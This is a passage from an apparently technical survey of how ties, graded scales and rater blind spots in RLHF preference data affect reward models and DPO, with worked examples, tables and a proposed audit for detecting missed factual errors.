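In these experiments, "tie" meant a small difference in an automatic score. In a later translation test, Chen and colleagues instead counted a pair as a tie when different measures ranked it in opposite orders, and the tie-aware versions beat ordinary DPO on every measure. They also did better on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where a tie was two randomly chosen solutions to a problem the model had solved correctly in all eight attempts. According to the researchers, they kept more of the answers that had already been correct.

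The mathematics ties are the safest of the three kinds because a gold label confirmed that both answers were right, though one solution may still have contained a flawed step. None of the three kinds shows what happens when people declare the ties.

### Half-wins and graded scales

A graded scale avoids a sharp division between wins and ties. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, convert each judgement into a number $z$ between 0 and 1 that estimates the share of people who would prefer the first output. A clear win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a clear loss as 0. The reward model then minimises

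$$-z\log\sigma(d) - (1-z)\log\sigma(-d)$$

With only those three values, this is the half-win method. For finer scales, the researchers suggest telling raters what each label means in numbers, for example that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the output. The loss then needs no extra parameters, whereas Rao and Kupper's formula would need several thresholds.

The method assumes that the labels' average equals the true share of people who prefer the first output. If that share is 80%, raters who can only pick a winner should pick the first output 80% of the time. With a tie option, they might pick it 60% of the time and declare a tie the other 40%. Counting each tie as 0.5, the average is still 0.8, but the variance of a single label falls from 0.16 to 0.06, so the reward model needs fewer labels to find the right margin. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that under their assumption,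 any such scale has the same ideal solution as binary labels and leaves the reward model less able to fit noise.

This is compatible with the finding that half-wins shrink margins because the two papers define the true margin differently. Liu, Ge and Zhu mean the difference in reward before the rater's threshold blurs it. Liu, Pan and colleagues mean the margin that predicts how often people would choose each output if they had to pick one. If raters break ties at random, a reward model trained on half-wins gets the second margin right but underestimates the first.

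In the experiments, a large reward model supplied a preference probability for each pair in a public dataset, and the researchers drew labels at four levels of detail. They trained two small models five times on each kind of label and tested them on RewardBench:

| Labels | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Win or loss | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Win, tie or loss | 80.2% | 85.8% |
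| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding the tie. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, accuracy rose by at most about half a point.

A second experiment kept the dataset at 32,768 pairs and varied the share of ties. With up to 75% ties, accuracy on RewardBench changed by less than two points. The reward models' confidence changed much more. With no ties, the Gemma model's average loss, measured against the large model's probabilities, was 6.48, compared with 0.69 for a model that predicted 50% for every pair. With a quarter of the pairs tied, the Gemma model's loss fell to 0.60. Training only on ties failed, because a model can fit such data perfectly by giving every output the same score.

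Since the researchers drew the labels to satisfy their assumption, the results don't show that human labels satisfy it. The researchers call the assumption the "wisdom of the crowd", after a 1907 report on a competition to guess the weight of an ox. The 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. The organisers could check that average on a scale, but in reward modelling the method's target is the population's preference itself. If most people overlook the date in the Suez pair, the labels can match that preference perfectly without showing which answer is correct.

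Liu, Pan and colleagues object to tie models partly because developers have to choose $\nu$, and that choice does affect the estimated margin. In the experiment by Findeis and colleagues, about 63% of judgements favoured the accurate answer, 19% favoured the altered one and 18% were ties. Dropping the ties gives a margin of 1.20 for accuracy, and counting them as half-wins gives 0.94. Rao and Kupper's formula gives 0.99 if $\nu$ is fitted to these votes but 1.41 if $\nu$ is fixed at 3. A higher $\nu$ implies more ties at any given margin, so the same share of ties then corresponds to a larger margin.

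### Both good or both bad?

Every method so far treats a tie between two excellent answers the same as a tie between two useless ones, because only the margin between the answers counts. *When Labelers Stay Silent* (2026) sorts ties into "both good" and "both bad" to recover this distinction. Its training objectives are meant to move the policy towards high-reward outputs without shifting it arbitrarily in response to unreliable labels.

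The paper reports that when training objectives model ties properly, labels from small AI models lead to better-aligned policies than forced choices by large AI models or human experts. It concludes that accounting for a labeller's limits matters more than using a more capable labeller. That is plausible when the two outputs are close, because a forced choice then adds mostly noise. It can't hold when the weaker labeller misses an error, because only a labeller who can find the error will record the right preference.

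The split also makes a false tie more dangerous. An ordinary tie only indicates that the two Suez answers are equally good. If a rater marks them "both good" and training raises the reward of each by 1, then with $\beta$ at 0.5 each answer becomes about 7.4 times as likely relative to the alternatives. The policy then gives both the right year and the wrong year more often. "Both bad" carries the opposite risk, because a rater who dislikes two clumsy answers may push down the only correct one.

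### Are close pairs worth labelling?

Chen and colleagues' results with ordinary DPO suggest dropping close pairs, but other experiments suggest keeping them. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) found that when labelling budgets are limited, labelling pairs with small margins generally works better than labelling random pairs or pairs with large margins. *From Individual to Common* (2026) introduces a dataset for subjective tasks in which the two outputs differ only subtly. Models trained on it outperformed models trained on pairs with obvious gaps in quality. Preferences that several judges shared were an especially efficient training signal.

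These findings are compatible because a pair can be close for the reward model but clear to the rater. A small margin may mean only that the model hasn't yet learned the difference. In that case, a label from a rater who sees the difference is more useful than another label on an easy pair, and developers who drop every pair with a small margin lose such labels. A rater's declared tie is better evidence than a small margin that another label from the same rater would add little.

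### When the tie is false

Every method that trains on ties treats a tie as evidence that the two outputs have equal or nearly equal rewards. Both tie formulas make a tie most likely when the rewards are equal, and the loss for half-wins is lowest there. On the Suez pair, these methods train the reward model to score the right year and the wrong year the same. The ideal policy then keeps the reference policy's ratio between the two answers' probabilities, which is desirable for two good translations but does nothing to correct the wrong year here.

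To compare the damage, suppose the reward model gives the same margin to all pairs in which one answer has a wrong date. In one case, 30% of raters notice the date, and 90% of those choose the correct answer. The rest see no difference and declare a tie if they can. If they have to choose, most pick the wrong answer because it is longer. In the other case, nobody notices the date. The margins in favour of the correct answer are as follows:

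| Treatment | 30% notice | Nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| Drop ties | 2.20 | no labels |
| Davidson, $\nu = 1$ | 0.98 | 0 |
| Rao–Kupper, $\nu = 3$ | 0.56 | 0 |
| Half a win each | 0.49 | 0 |
| Forced choice, 60% of the rest pick the wrong answer | 0.20 | −0.41 |
| Forced choice, 75% of the rest pick the wrong answer | −0.22 | −1.10 |

Modelling a false tie does less harm than a lopsided forced choice. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a margin of −0.41 multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by nearly 60, while a margin of 0 leaves them unchanged. But modelling the ties cancels more than half of the margin that the attentive raters contributed, whereas dropping the ties keeps the full 2.20.

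Dropping ties works so well in this example because a tie depends only on whether the rater checked the date. A rater who doesn't check will miss an error of one year as easily as an error of twenty-seven. If the chance of a tie is the same at every margin, dropping ties loses no information about the margin. In Rao and Kupper's formula and in Davidson's, however, ties become rarer as the margin grows. That assumption is reasonable for clarity or tone, which a rater perceives just by reading, but not for facts that a rater has to look up.

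Dropping ties is therefore safer when the difference that matters is hard to check and at least some raters catch it. Modelling them is better when a gold label confirms that both outputs are correct, or when a reader would easily see any difference, as with the two clarifying questions about an outdoor running routine in HH-RLHF.

Discarding the tie is also risky if nobody catches the error. The reward model will score the two answers by what it learned from other pairs, and if longer answers won those, it may score the answer with the wrong year higher. Modelling the tie would pull the margin between the scores back towards zero, but it wouldn't teach the policy the right date either.

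Dropping, guessing or modelling ties does not correct the cases where raters miss an error and record a preference. In Findeis and colleagues' experiment, raters had a tie option but chose the altered answer about as often as they declared a tie. The option is still useful because developers can later check a sample of the ties against gold labels and decide whether to drop or model the rest. If raters are forced to choose, developers cannot tell which labels were ties.

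## Can tied pairs teach a model to ignore irrelevant features?

Besides collecting ties from raters, developers can create them by pairing two equally good answers that differ in a spurious feature, such as length, and labeling one at random as the winner. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) call this tie training in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. The random labels contain no information about quality, but they can correct a model's reliance on the spurious feature, which more ordinary labels may not do.

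### Why correct labels can still reward length

Style sways raters, but even if they always picked the better answer, longer answers might still win more often because careful answers tend to be longer. A model trained on these labels could then learn to favour length.

For example, suppose that the better answer is the longer one in 70% of pairs. The model also has its own estimate of which answer is better, but this estimate is right only 80% of the time, regardless of length. With unlimited correct labels, the best-fitting margin is

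$$m = 1.39\,e + 0.85\,l$$

where $e$ is +1 if the model's estimate favours the first answer and −1 if it favours the second, and $l$ is +1 or −1 depending on which answer is longer. The weights are $\ln(0.8/0.2)$ and $\ln(0.7/0.3)$. Length gets a weight because it contains information about quality that the model's estimate misses. But the weight also applies when two answers are equally good. With $\beta$ at 0.1, DPO would multiply the odds of the longer one by about 4,800.

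Moya and colleagues analyse the general case for a log-linear policy, in which each output's probability is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features. They divide the features into causal ones, which make an output better, and spurious ones. Let $\Delta$ be the features of the chosen output minus those of the rejected one, and let $\theta$ be the change in the weights since the reference policy. The margin is then $\beta\,\theta\cdot\Delta$. If margins are small, training settles where

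$$\Sigma\,\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu, \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta], \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\Delta^{\top}]$$

With one causal feature $c$ and one spurious feature $s$, the spurious weight is

$$\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{cs}^2}$$

The first term in the numerator comes from the average difference between winners and losers, such as winners being longer. The second comes from the correlation between the spurious feature and the causal one. According to the paper's main theorem, the spurious weight is nonzero if either is present, unless the two terms cancel exactly, which the theorem treats as having probability zero.

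That exclusion leaves out the important case where raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula and respond only to causal features, and the model has error-free measurements of those features. The terms then cancel, because fitting the formula to unlimited choices recovers the raters' weights, including a weight of zero on length. In Moya and colleagues' simulation of such raters, the spurious weight rose early in training and then drifted down, but was still above the predicted value after 15,000 steps. Stopping training early can therefore leave some weight on length even in this case.

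With unlimited data and full training, a reward model can still give weight to a spurious feature if it can't fully detect what makes an answer good, as in the example above, or if raters respond to the spurious feature itself. Both conditions are likely with language models.

A test on a small neural network illustrates the first possibility. The network's inputs mixed causal features with a shortcut that tracked quality with much less noise. When Moya and colleagues reversed the shortcut's relationship to quality, the network ranked only about 25% of pairs correctly, and training on 128,000 pairs instead of 2,000 did not help. When ties made up a quarter of a large enough training set, accuracy rose to about 70%.

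### How a coin toss removes the weight

On average, a randomly labelled tie has the same effect as half a win for each output, so it pulls the margin towards zero. If the two outputs have identical causal features, those features cancel and the margin is $\beta\,\theta_s\cdot\Delta_s$, so training can lower the loss on that pair only by changing the spurious weights $\theta_s$. This pull stops once the margin reaches zero, so ties alone would not train the model to penalize long answers.

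The labels have to be random because raters' own picks might favour the longer answer. Adding randomly labelled ties to the earlier example changes the weights as follows, if the model's estimate also treats the tied answers as equal:

| Share of ties in the training data | Weight on length | Weight on the model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.85 | 1.39 |
| 10% | 0.71 | 1.36 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 1.34 |
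| 50% | 0.32 | 1.34 |

With 30% ties, DPO would multiply the odds of the longer of two equally good answers by about 140 instead of 4,800. The weight on length doesn't reach zero because the ordinary pairs keep pushing it up.

Ties work better when the answers differ more in the spurious feature. If $\alpha$ is the share of ordinary pairs, $\lambda_0$ the average squared spurious difference in those pairs and $\sigma^2$ the same average in the ties, Moya and colleagues prove that in a simple case the spurious weights shrink to at most

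$$\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0 + (1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

of their original size. With 30% ties, this is 70% if the ties differ as much as ordinary pairs do, but 32% if the average squared difference is five times as large. Tests on linear models matched the formula.

Ties can also indirectly correct the weights on causal features. When causal and spurious features are correlated, training splits the credit for a good answer between them. In one simulation, adding ties closed about 80% of the gap between the learned causal weights and the weights the model would have learned from causal features alone.

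The proof makes three main assumptions:

- The policy is log-linear, so training changes only the weights on a fixed set of features.
- Margins are well below 1, so a straight line is a good approximation to the logistic curve.
- Adding ties doesn't strengthen the other influences that push up the spurious weights. This stability assumption holds automatically if causal and spurious features are uncorrelated and winners differ from losers only on average, but badly chosen ties could violate it when several features are correlated.

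Language models can strongly violate the second assumption. In a later experiment, a model's typical margin between equally good hotels was about 5 before tie training. The theory explains why ties might help such a model, but the evidence that they do comes from experiments.

### Choosing a hotel by its street number

Moya and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to choose the better of two invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and some amenities determined a hotel's true quality. Seven other details did not affect it: street number, floor number, building age, renovation year, chain tier, lobby size and number of employees. In the training data, better hotels almost always had more attractive values for all seven, such as a newer building and a larger lobby.

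The researchers trained the model with DPO on 5,000 correctly labelled pairs, with or without ties. The ties made up 30% of the combined data and paired hotels of nearly equal quality. In "informative" ties, one hotel had the most attractive irrelevant details and the other the least attractive, with the label chosen at random. In "non-informative" ties, the irrelevant details still followed quality, so two nearly equal hotels differed little in them. The table shows how often each model chose the better hotel:

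| Training data | Details still track quality | Details unrelated to quality | Relationship reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| Non-informative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| One quarter of ties informative | 89% | 83% | 83% |
| All ties informative | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Extra training data can't explain the whole gain, because there were as many non-informative ties as informative ones. In a separate set of runs, accuracy in the reversed test rose from 64% to about 76% when ties made up just 10% of the data, and to 86% when they made up half.

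Even with informative ties, the model's accuracy was nine points lower when the irrelevant details were unrelated to quality than when they tracked it. If the model had simply learned to ignore these details, it should have scored about the same in all three tests, unless the test sets differed in difficulty.

Identifying nearly equal pairs was also easier in the experiment than in real preference training, because the researchers had a formula for each hotel's quality. Raters comparing two answers about history or medicine have no such formula.

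### Which ties help most?

A model learns nothing from a tie on which it already has no margin. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore propose training a model on ordinary pairs first, measuring its margin on each available tie, and keeping the ties with the largest margins in either direction. They then train a new model on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties.

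A large margin is useful for two reasons. The slope of the loss is steeper there, so the tie pushes harder on the weights. A large margin also suggests that the two answers differ in the particular features that the model relies on most. If the spurious differences follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of correlations as in the training data, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to

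$$m\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)$$

A tie with a margin of 2 should therefore help about three times as much as one with a margin of 1, and twelve times as much as one with a margin of 0.5. The formula predicts the first small change in the weights. It becomes less accurate as developers add ties, because each tie reduces the margins on similar ones.

The researchers also derived a more exact score, which estimates how much each tie would reduce the model's reliance on spurious features. Computing it requires a gradient for every tie and an estimate of the loss's curvature, whereas computing the margin requires only running the model and the reference policy. In the log-linear tests, selecting ties by margin worked almost as well as using the exact score, and 100 selected ties improved accuracy as much as about 300 random ones.

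For the language-model tests, the researchers made ties by editing the winning answer. In one example, both versions describe a hotel that costs $101 a night, has 4.5 stars and is 5.7 miles from the convention center. The edit changes the building's age from 19 to 41 years, the chain from Standard to Budget and the staff from 130 to 46. The versions are known to be equally good without anyone comparing them, because the edit changes nothing that determines quality.

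A second task used pairs of real answers, one safe and one unsafe, from a public dataset. The researchers inserted blue diamond emojis into the answers and usually gave the safe one more. A tie consisted of a safe answer with its diamonds and the same answer without them. The table shows accuracy for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct after training on 5,000 ordinary pairs plus ties from a pool of 2,000:

| Ties added | Hotels, relationship reversed | Hotels, details unrelated to quality | Emojis, relationship reversed | Emojis, placed at random |
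|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 chosen at random | 75% | 86% | 59% | 78% |
| 500 with the largest margins | 92% | 93% | 68% | 81% |
| All 2,000 | 95% | 96% | 76% | 84% |

Without ties, the model chose the better hotel only 31% of the time in the reversed test, compared with 64% in the first paper's experiment. One likely reason is that the second experiment added to each hotel's quality a random amount that the description did not show. The irrelevant details followed the total quality, including this hidden amount, so during training they provided information about quality that the price and star rating did not.

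Ignoring a shortcut can lower accuracy while the shortcut still works. In the emoji test, accuracy under the original relationship fell from 96% without ties to 93% with all 2,000 ties, although in the hotel test it stayed at 98%. In a single run with a larger model, Qwen3-4B, 500 selected ties again did better than 500 random ones in the reversed hotel test (63% versus 27%).

A model can become more accurate without relying less on the spurious feature. *Selective Tie Learning* also tests adding ties to a model that has already finished ordinary training. With all 2,000 ties, this raised accuracy on hotels whose details were unrelated to quality from 73% to 87%. But the typical margin between two versions of the same hotel rose slightly, from about 5.2 to 5.7. Training from the start with the same ties reduced that margin to about 0.7. Developers who use tie training should therefore measure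 margins on new ties as well as accuracy.

### What if raters can only judge appearances?

Tie training needs pairs that are equally good, but raters with a blind spot may call two answers equal when one contains an error. In an online discussion of the method, a critic gave an example of how this could limit it. Suppose raters label answers at a glance, and how good an answer looks at a glance has a correlation of 0.8 with its true quality. The model will then learn to make answers look good at a glance, because that best predicts the labels. Nobody can observe true quality directly. Careful checking has a correlation of 0.95 with it, but the mistakes raters still make are mostly ones they would also make at a glance. The critic suggested collecting pairs that tie after careful checking but differ at a glance.

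The researchers agreed that such ties would reduce the weight the model gives to looking good at a glance, but could not make the model's judgments better than the careful judge's. They had designed tie training for models that generalise badly from correct labels, not for models trained on wrong labels. The critic found the idea plausible but wanted it tested before drawing conclusions. Neither paper tests it, because in both the researchers constructed the ties from known differences instead of relying on fallible raters.

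The researchers objected to asking the careful judge to pick the slightly better answer in each close pair instead of tossing a coin, because style is most likely to sway a judge when two answers are almost equal. If the picks lean even slightly towards the more polished answer, they could increase the weight the model gives to polish.

A false tie could also increase that weight. Suppose a rater who doesn't check dates calls the two Suez answers equal, but the model already scores the correct, plain answer higher than the wrong, fluent one. Training the model to score them equally lowers the weight on accuracy and raises the weight on fluency.

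Editing avoids much of this risk. If developers rewrite the fluent paragraph as a plain sentence but leave the year as 1896, the two versions are equally inaccurate, and nobody has to know when the canal opened. Moya and colleagues suggest such edits when developers suspect that a feature such as verbosity or formatting is spurious. Someone still has to check that the edit changed only the style. A varied set of ties could also reduce the model's reliance on spurious features that nobody has identified, as long as some pairs differ in them.

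An easier method labels two answers written for other prompts as a tie for the current one. Developers don't need to know which feature is spurious, but *Selective Tie Learning* points out that such answers generally differ in substance too, so the theory doesn't cover them.

To see how edited ties would affect a blind spot, suppose that raters compare correct and wrong answers, and that the correct one is shorter in half the pairs. Raters who notice the error choose the correct answer 90% of the time, and the others choose the longer answer 75% of the time. A reward model with one weight for accuracy and one for length would learn the following margins in favour of the correct answer when it is the shorter one:

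| Training data | 30% of raters notice the error | Nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| No ties | −0.22 | −1.10 |
| 30% ties that differ only in length | 0.00 | −0.73 |
| Enough ties to remove the weight on length | 0.49 | 0 |

If some raters notice the error, ties can keep the preference for length from outweighing their votes. If no raters notice it, ties can at best reduce the reward margin between right and wrong answers to zero, which leaves the policy with the same ratio of right to wrong answers as the reference policy.

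The calculation also depends on the correct answer being longer in some pairs. If the wrong answer were always longer, the labels would favour wrong answers overall. A reward model with no weight on length could then fit those labels by giving accuracy a negative weight.

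## How can a blind spot be detected?

A developer can't tell from preference pairs alone which errors raters overlook, so finding a blind spot requires more data. The cheapest additions are a tie button and a second judgement from the same rater, and the most informative is a gold label.

### Repeats and a tie button

When raters split evenly between two outputs, *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) gives three explanations that fit the votes equally well. Every rater may waver and choose each output half the time. Half the raters may firmly prefer one output and half the other. Or nobody may have a preference, and everyone picks at random because the form requires a choice. If the labels are anonymous forced choices, no statistical method can distinguish these cases, however many labels there are.

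Asking the same rater twice and letting raters declare no preference would separate them:

| Cause of the even split | Two raters disagree | One rater's two answers differ | Raters declare no preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two opposed groups | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Real cases are usually mixtures. For each rater, let $m$ be the chance of preferring the first output minus the chance of preferring the second, and let $a$ be the chance of having no preference. Saravanan and colleagues define

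$$\mu = \mathbb{E}[m], \qquad \tau = \operatorname{Var}(m), \qquad \alpha = \mathbb{E}[a]$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall preference, $\tau$ the lasting disagreement between raters and $\alpha$ the share of responses without a preference. Forced choices reveal only $\mu$, because the share of raters who choose the first output, $(1+\mu)/2$, depends only on $\mu$. Any values of $\alpha$ and $\tau$ with $\alpha \le 1-|\mu|$ and $\tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$ would produce the same votes. A 70 to 30 split could therefore mean that 40% of raters prefer the first output and the other 60% choose at random.

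A tie button reveals $\alpha$ directly. Repeats reveal $\tau$, because raters who have lasting preferences disagree with themselves less often than with each other:

$$D_{\text{different raters}} - D_{\text{same rater}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

The formulas assume that raters without a preference choose either output with equal probability. If they pick the longer output instead, forced choices don't even reveal $\mu$. The formulas also assume that a rater's two answers are independent, but a rater who remembers the first answer may repeat it. Spacing the repeats out and swapping the outputs' positions would help. However, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that stressful labelling work may shift raters' preferences over time. If so, answers given far apart could differ for that reason alone.

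Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data, with 512 anonymous labels per comparison, plus up to 64 repeats and 64 labels that allowed abstention. Most real pairs have one label, so a developer would have to pool pairs of the same kind. In *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements*, Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result about voting. Pairwise comparisons are not enough to calculate several standard measures of disagreement, which require information about how voters rank three options at a time.

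People also differ in how readily they declare a tie. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared 120 pairs of answers. In 63% of the cases where two annotators disagreed, one had declared a tie and the other had picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they usually chose the same one. A forced choice would have hidden most of this disagreement over whether the answers differed.

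Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for inconsistent raters in two existing datasets with ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, which contains ratings of AI answers, they found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of these cases, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100.

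In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful a prompt was. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, because consistent raters tended to rate prompts as more harmful. That link may be partly arithmetic, since a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 can't be very inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

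A rater can be perfectly consistent and still have a blind spot. Someone who never checks dates may choose the fluent Suez answer every time, and someone who declares a tie may have missed a real difference between the answers. Ghafouri and colleagues point out a similar problem with instructions. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency check, even if the developer meant something else.

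### Response time, confidence and disagreement

Some developers already store information that could reveal a weak preference, such as the rater's response time. People often decide faster when their preference is stronger, but some people are faster than others, and longer texts take longer to read. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares response times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those by one rater, and trains a reward model to give larger margins to the faster choices in each group.

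With simulated response times, this method needed only 61% to 83% as much data to match an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. It did poorly with real response times from MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair. Those times may have been misleading because raters also had to explain their choices and answer other questions. Training on agreement among the four raters worked better, improving accuracy on *RewardBench 2* by 3.0 points. Training on raters' own statements that a preference was "slight" or "clear" improved it by only 0.6 points, which could be due to chance.

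Disagreement is common, but most of it concerns style. Zhang and colleagues found raters on opposite sides in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2, leaving out those with only ties and slight preferences. They read samples of these pairs and noted the causes, of which a pair could have several:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
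| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an output | 14% | 24% |

A developer who reviews the pairs that raters disagreed on will find some errors that only some raters noticed, among many more differences of taste. Looking for small margins in a reward model's scores doesn't help to find these pairs. When Zhang and colleagues tried it, ordinary reward models did slightly worse than chance. Models that predicted a range of rewards for each output did better, but the best ranked a pair that divided raters above one that didn't only about 65% of the time.

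All these signs measure uncertainty, so they miss confident mistakes. If nobody checks the date and 90% of raters choose the fluent Suez answer, two raters will agree 82% of the time. They would agree just as often if 90% had chosen the correct answer. Raters can also choose wrongly without being slow or hesitant, as the experiment with AI-written assertions showed. In Wu's experiment, when people didn't notice that their choice had been swapped, their justifications were as long and took as much time as those for choices they had really made.

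### Planted errors and gold labels

A developer who plants an error knows which output is wrong and where, so getting a gold label takes little effort. McAleese and colleagues did this with bugs. Planting errors also lets the developer choose which kinds to test, including kinds that may rarely occur naturally.

The pairs in Findeis and colleagues' experiment were realistic in that the two answers were separate attempts by the same model, so their wording usually differed. But some raters may have preferred one answer for its wording. Using two copies of a single answer, with one fact changed, removes that possibility, but it also lets the rater see at once what to look up, such as whether a date should be 1869 or 1896. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024) notes that such nearly identical pairs are rare in real use, so raters may catch more errors in the test than they would in ordinary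 work.

A developer can measure how often raters miss natural errors by comparing the raters' choices on ordinary outputs with gold labels. For code, these labels can come from a full test suite; for questions about a long text, from readers without a time limit; and for medicine or history, from experts who look up every claim. The sample should be random, because pairs that someone has already flagged contain more errors than usual.

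This can be expensive. If one pair in ten has a wrong date in exactly one of its answers, experts would have to check 3,850 pairs to find 385 of them. The costs in *DeepFact* imply about $300 per pair when each answer has twenty claims, so the checking would cost over $1.1 million.

Gold labels can also be wrong. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) cites an earlier study that re-examined 80 examples on which its three best automatic measures had all disagreed with the human label. The human label was wrong in 35 of them. These were unusually hard cases, so the figure is not a general error rate. If 10% of gold labels were wrong at random, a rater who was right 80% of the time would appear to be right 74% of the time. Errors that the experts share with the raters are worse, because the two groups then agree and the audit misses those errors.

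### An audit for wrong dates

Suppose a developer wants to know whether raters notice wrong years in answers about history. An audit could work as follows:

1. Define the edit. Start with an answer that is correct according to a reliable source, and move one year by between 5 and 30 years. Change no other fact.
2. Write each answer in two wordings. Give half the raters the wrong year in one wording and half in the other, so that a preference for either wording cancels out.
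3. Have a second person check, with the source, that the altered year is wrong and everything else still matches.
4. Put the sound and altered versions in random order. Mix these pairs with ordinary ones, and don't tell raters that some contain planted errors.
5. Let raters declare a tie, then ask those who do for their best guess. Record the tie, the choice and the rater's confidence.
6. At the end of the session, ask whether the rater noticed any false statements.

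The last question has to stay last because it would prompt raters to look for errors, and such a prompt sharply raised detection in Braz and colleagues' experiment. Asking raters to guess after a tie is useful because they may faintly perceive a difference that they would not report.

*DramaGrow* (2026), an audit of how AI judges rate serial dramas, used many of these steps with its human raters. It randomised the order, hid which pairs contained planted changes and offered the option "hard to distinguish". Raters also recorded their confidence, gave a main reason and quoted a passage as evidence. Checking the planted changes is worthwhile, since only 27 of the 30 shown to raters passed a majority-vote check.

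Editing an answer can leave traces that reveal which version was altered. When *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) inserts an error into a long answer, it also inserts a harmless passage at the same point in the correct version. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used a language model to rewrite each answer to add a feature such as jargon, then to rewrite the result to remove it. It compared these two rewrites with each other, so both versions had been through the same process.

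If $n$ independent comparisons produce a share $\hat{p}$ of choices for the sound version, the usual 95% interval is approximately

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

When raters choose the sound version about half the time, 385 comparisons give a 95% confidence interval of ±5 points, and 2,401 give ±2. Suppose they choose it in 204 of 385 comparisons, or 53%. The interval then runs from 48% to 58%. If a share $d$ of raters notice the error and choose the sound version, and the rest choose at random, the expected rate is $(1+d)/2$. The result is therefore compatible with anywhere from 0% to 16% of raters noticing the error.

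The Wilson interval is more accurate than this formula for rates close to 0% or 100%. Wu found that 91% of 200 swaps went unnoticed, with a Wilson interval of 86.2% to 94.2%. The swaps came from only 50 people, so the true uncertainty may be greater.

Both formulas count independent comparisons, and several judgements of one pair are not independent. An obscure date is hard for everyone. In *DramaGrow*, five raters judged each of 96 pairs, and the paper warns against treating the 480 records as independent samples. If $k$ raters judge each pair and their answers have a correlation of $\rho$, then $N$ judgements are worth about

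$$\frac{N}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, the 480 records would be worth about 218. Findeis and colleagues' 300 judgements covered only 100 pairs. The estimate that raters detected the difference 44% of the time would have an interval of ±9 points if the judgements were independent, and almost ±16 points if the three raters always agreed. Several judgements by one rater cause the same problem. The simplest solution is to use a new question for every comparison and give each rater only a few.

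### Showing that there is no preference

The 53% result leaves open whether raters have a preference, because the interval includes 50% but doesn't rule out a small preference. If the true rate were 58%, the reward model would learn a margin of 0.32, and training with $\beta$ at 0.1 would multiply the odds of the sound answer by about 25.

To show that any preference is negligible, a developer needs an equivalence test. Before collecting data, the developer chooses a range of rates that are close enough to 50%, such as 45% to 55%. One test must then show that the true rate is above 45%, and another that it is below 55%, each at the 5% level. Both tests succeed when the 90% confidence interval, which uses 1.645 instead of 1.96, lies within the range.

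With 204 out of 385, the 90% interval is 48.8% to 57.2%, so the result fails. With 459 out of 900, or 51%, the interval is 48.3% to 53.7%, so the result passes. Even if raters chose at random, an audit with 385 comparisons would pass only about a quarter of the time, and an audit would need about 860 comparisons to pass 80% of the time.

The range should depend on how a preference of that size would affect the trained policy. In the Suez calculation with $\beta$ at 0.1, a 55% preference for the wrong answer cut the policy's accuracy from 60% to 17%. A developer who trains that strongly should not treat 55% as negligible. Narrowing the range to 48–52% would require about 5,400 comparisons to keep the 80% chance of passing.

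*Can We Trust the Judges?* used a one-sided version of this idea, called a non-inferiority test, to check its planted errors. Two evaluators compared errors written by an expert with errors from an automatic system, without knowing which was which. The researchers decided in advance to allow the automatic errors to be up to 0.1 points worse on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. They later estimated that their 80 pairs gave a 77% chance of detecting non-inferiority.

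### When 50% hides two groups

An audit can pass an equivalence test even when every rater has a strong preference. Suppose the planted error is a popular myth, such as the claim that Einstein failed mathematics at school. Half the raters know the claim is false and choose the correct version 80% of the time, while the other half believe it and choose the correct version 20% of the time. The average is 50%, the same as if no rater had noticed a difference.

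Having each rater judge the same pair twice would reveal the two groups. Two randomly chosen raters would disagree 50% of the time, but a rater's own two answers would differ only 32% of the time. If everyone were choosing at random, these rates would be equal. By Saravanan and colleagues' formula, the gap of 18 points gives $\tau$ = 0.36.

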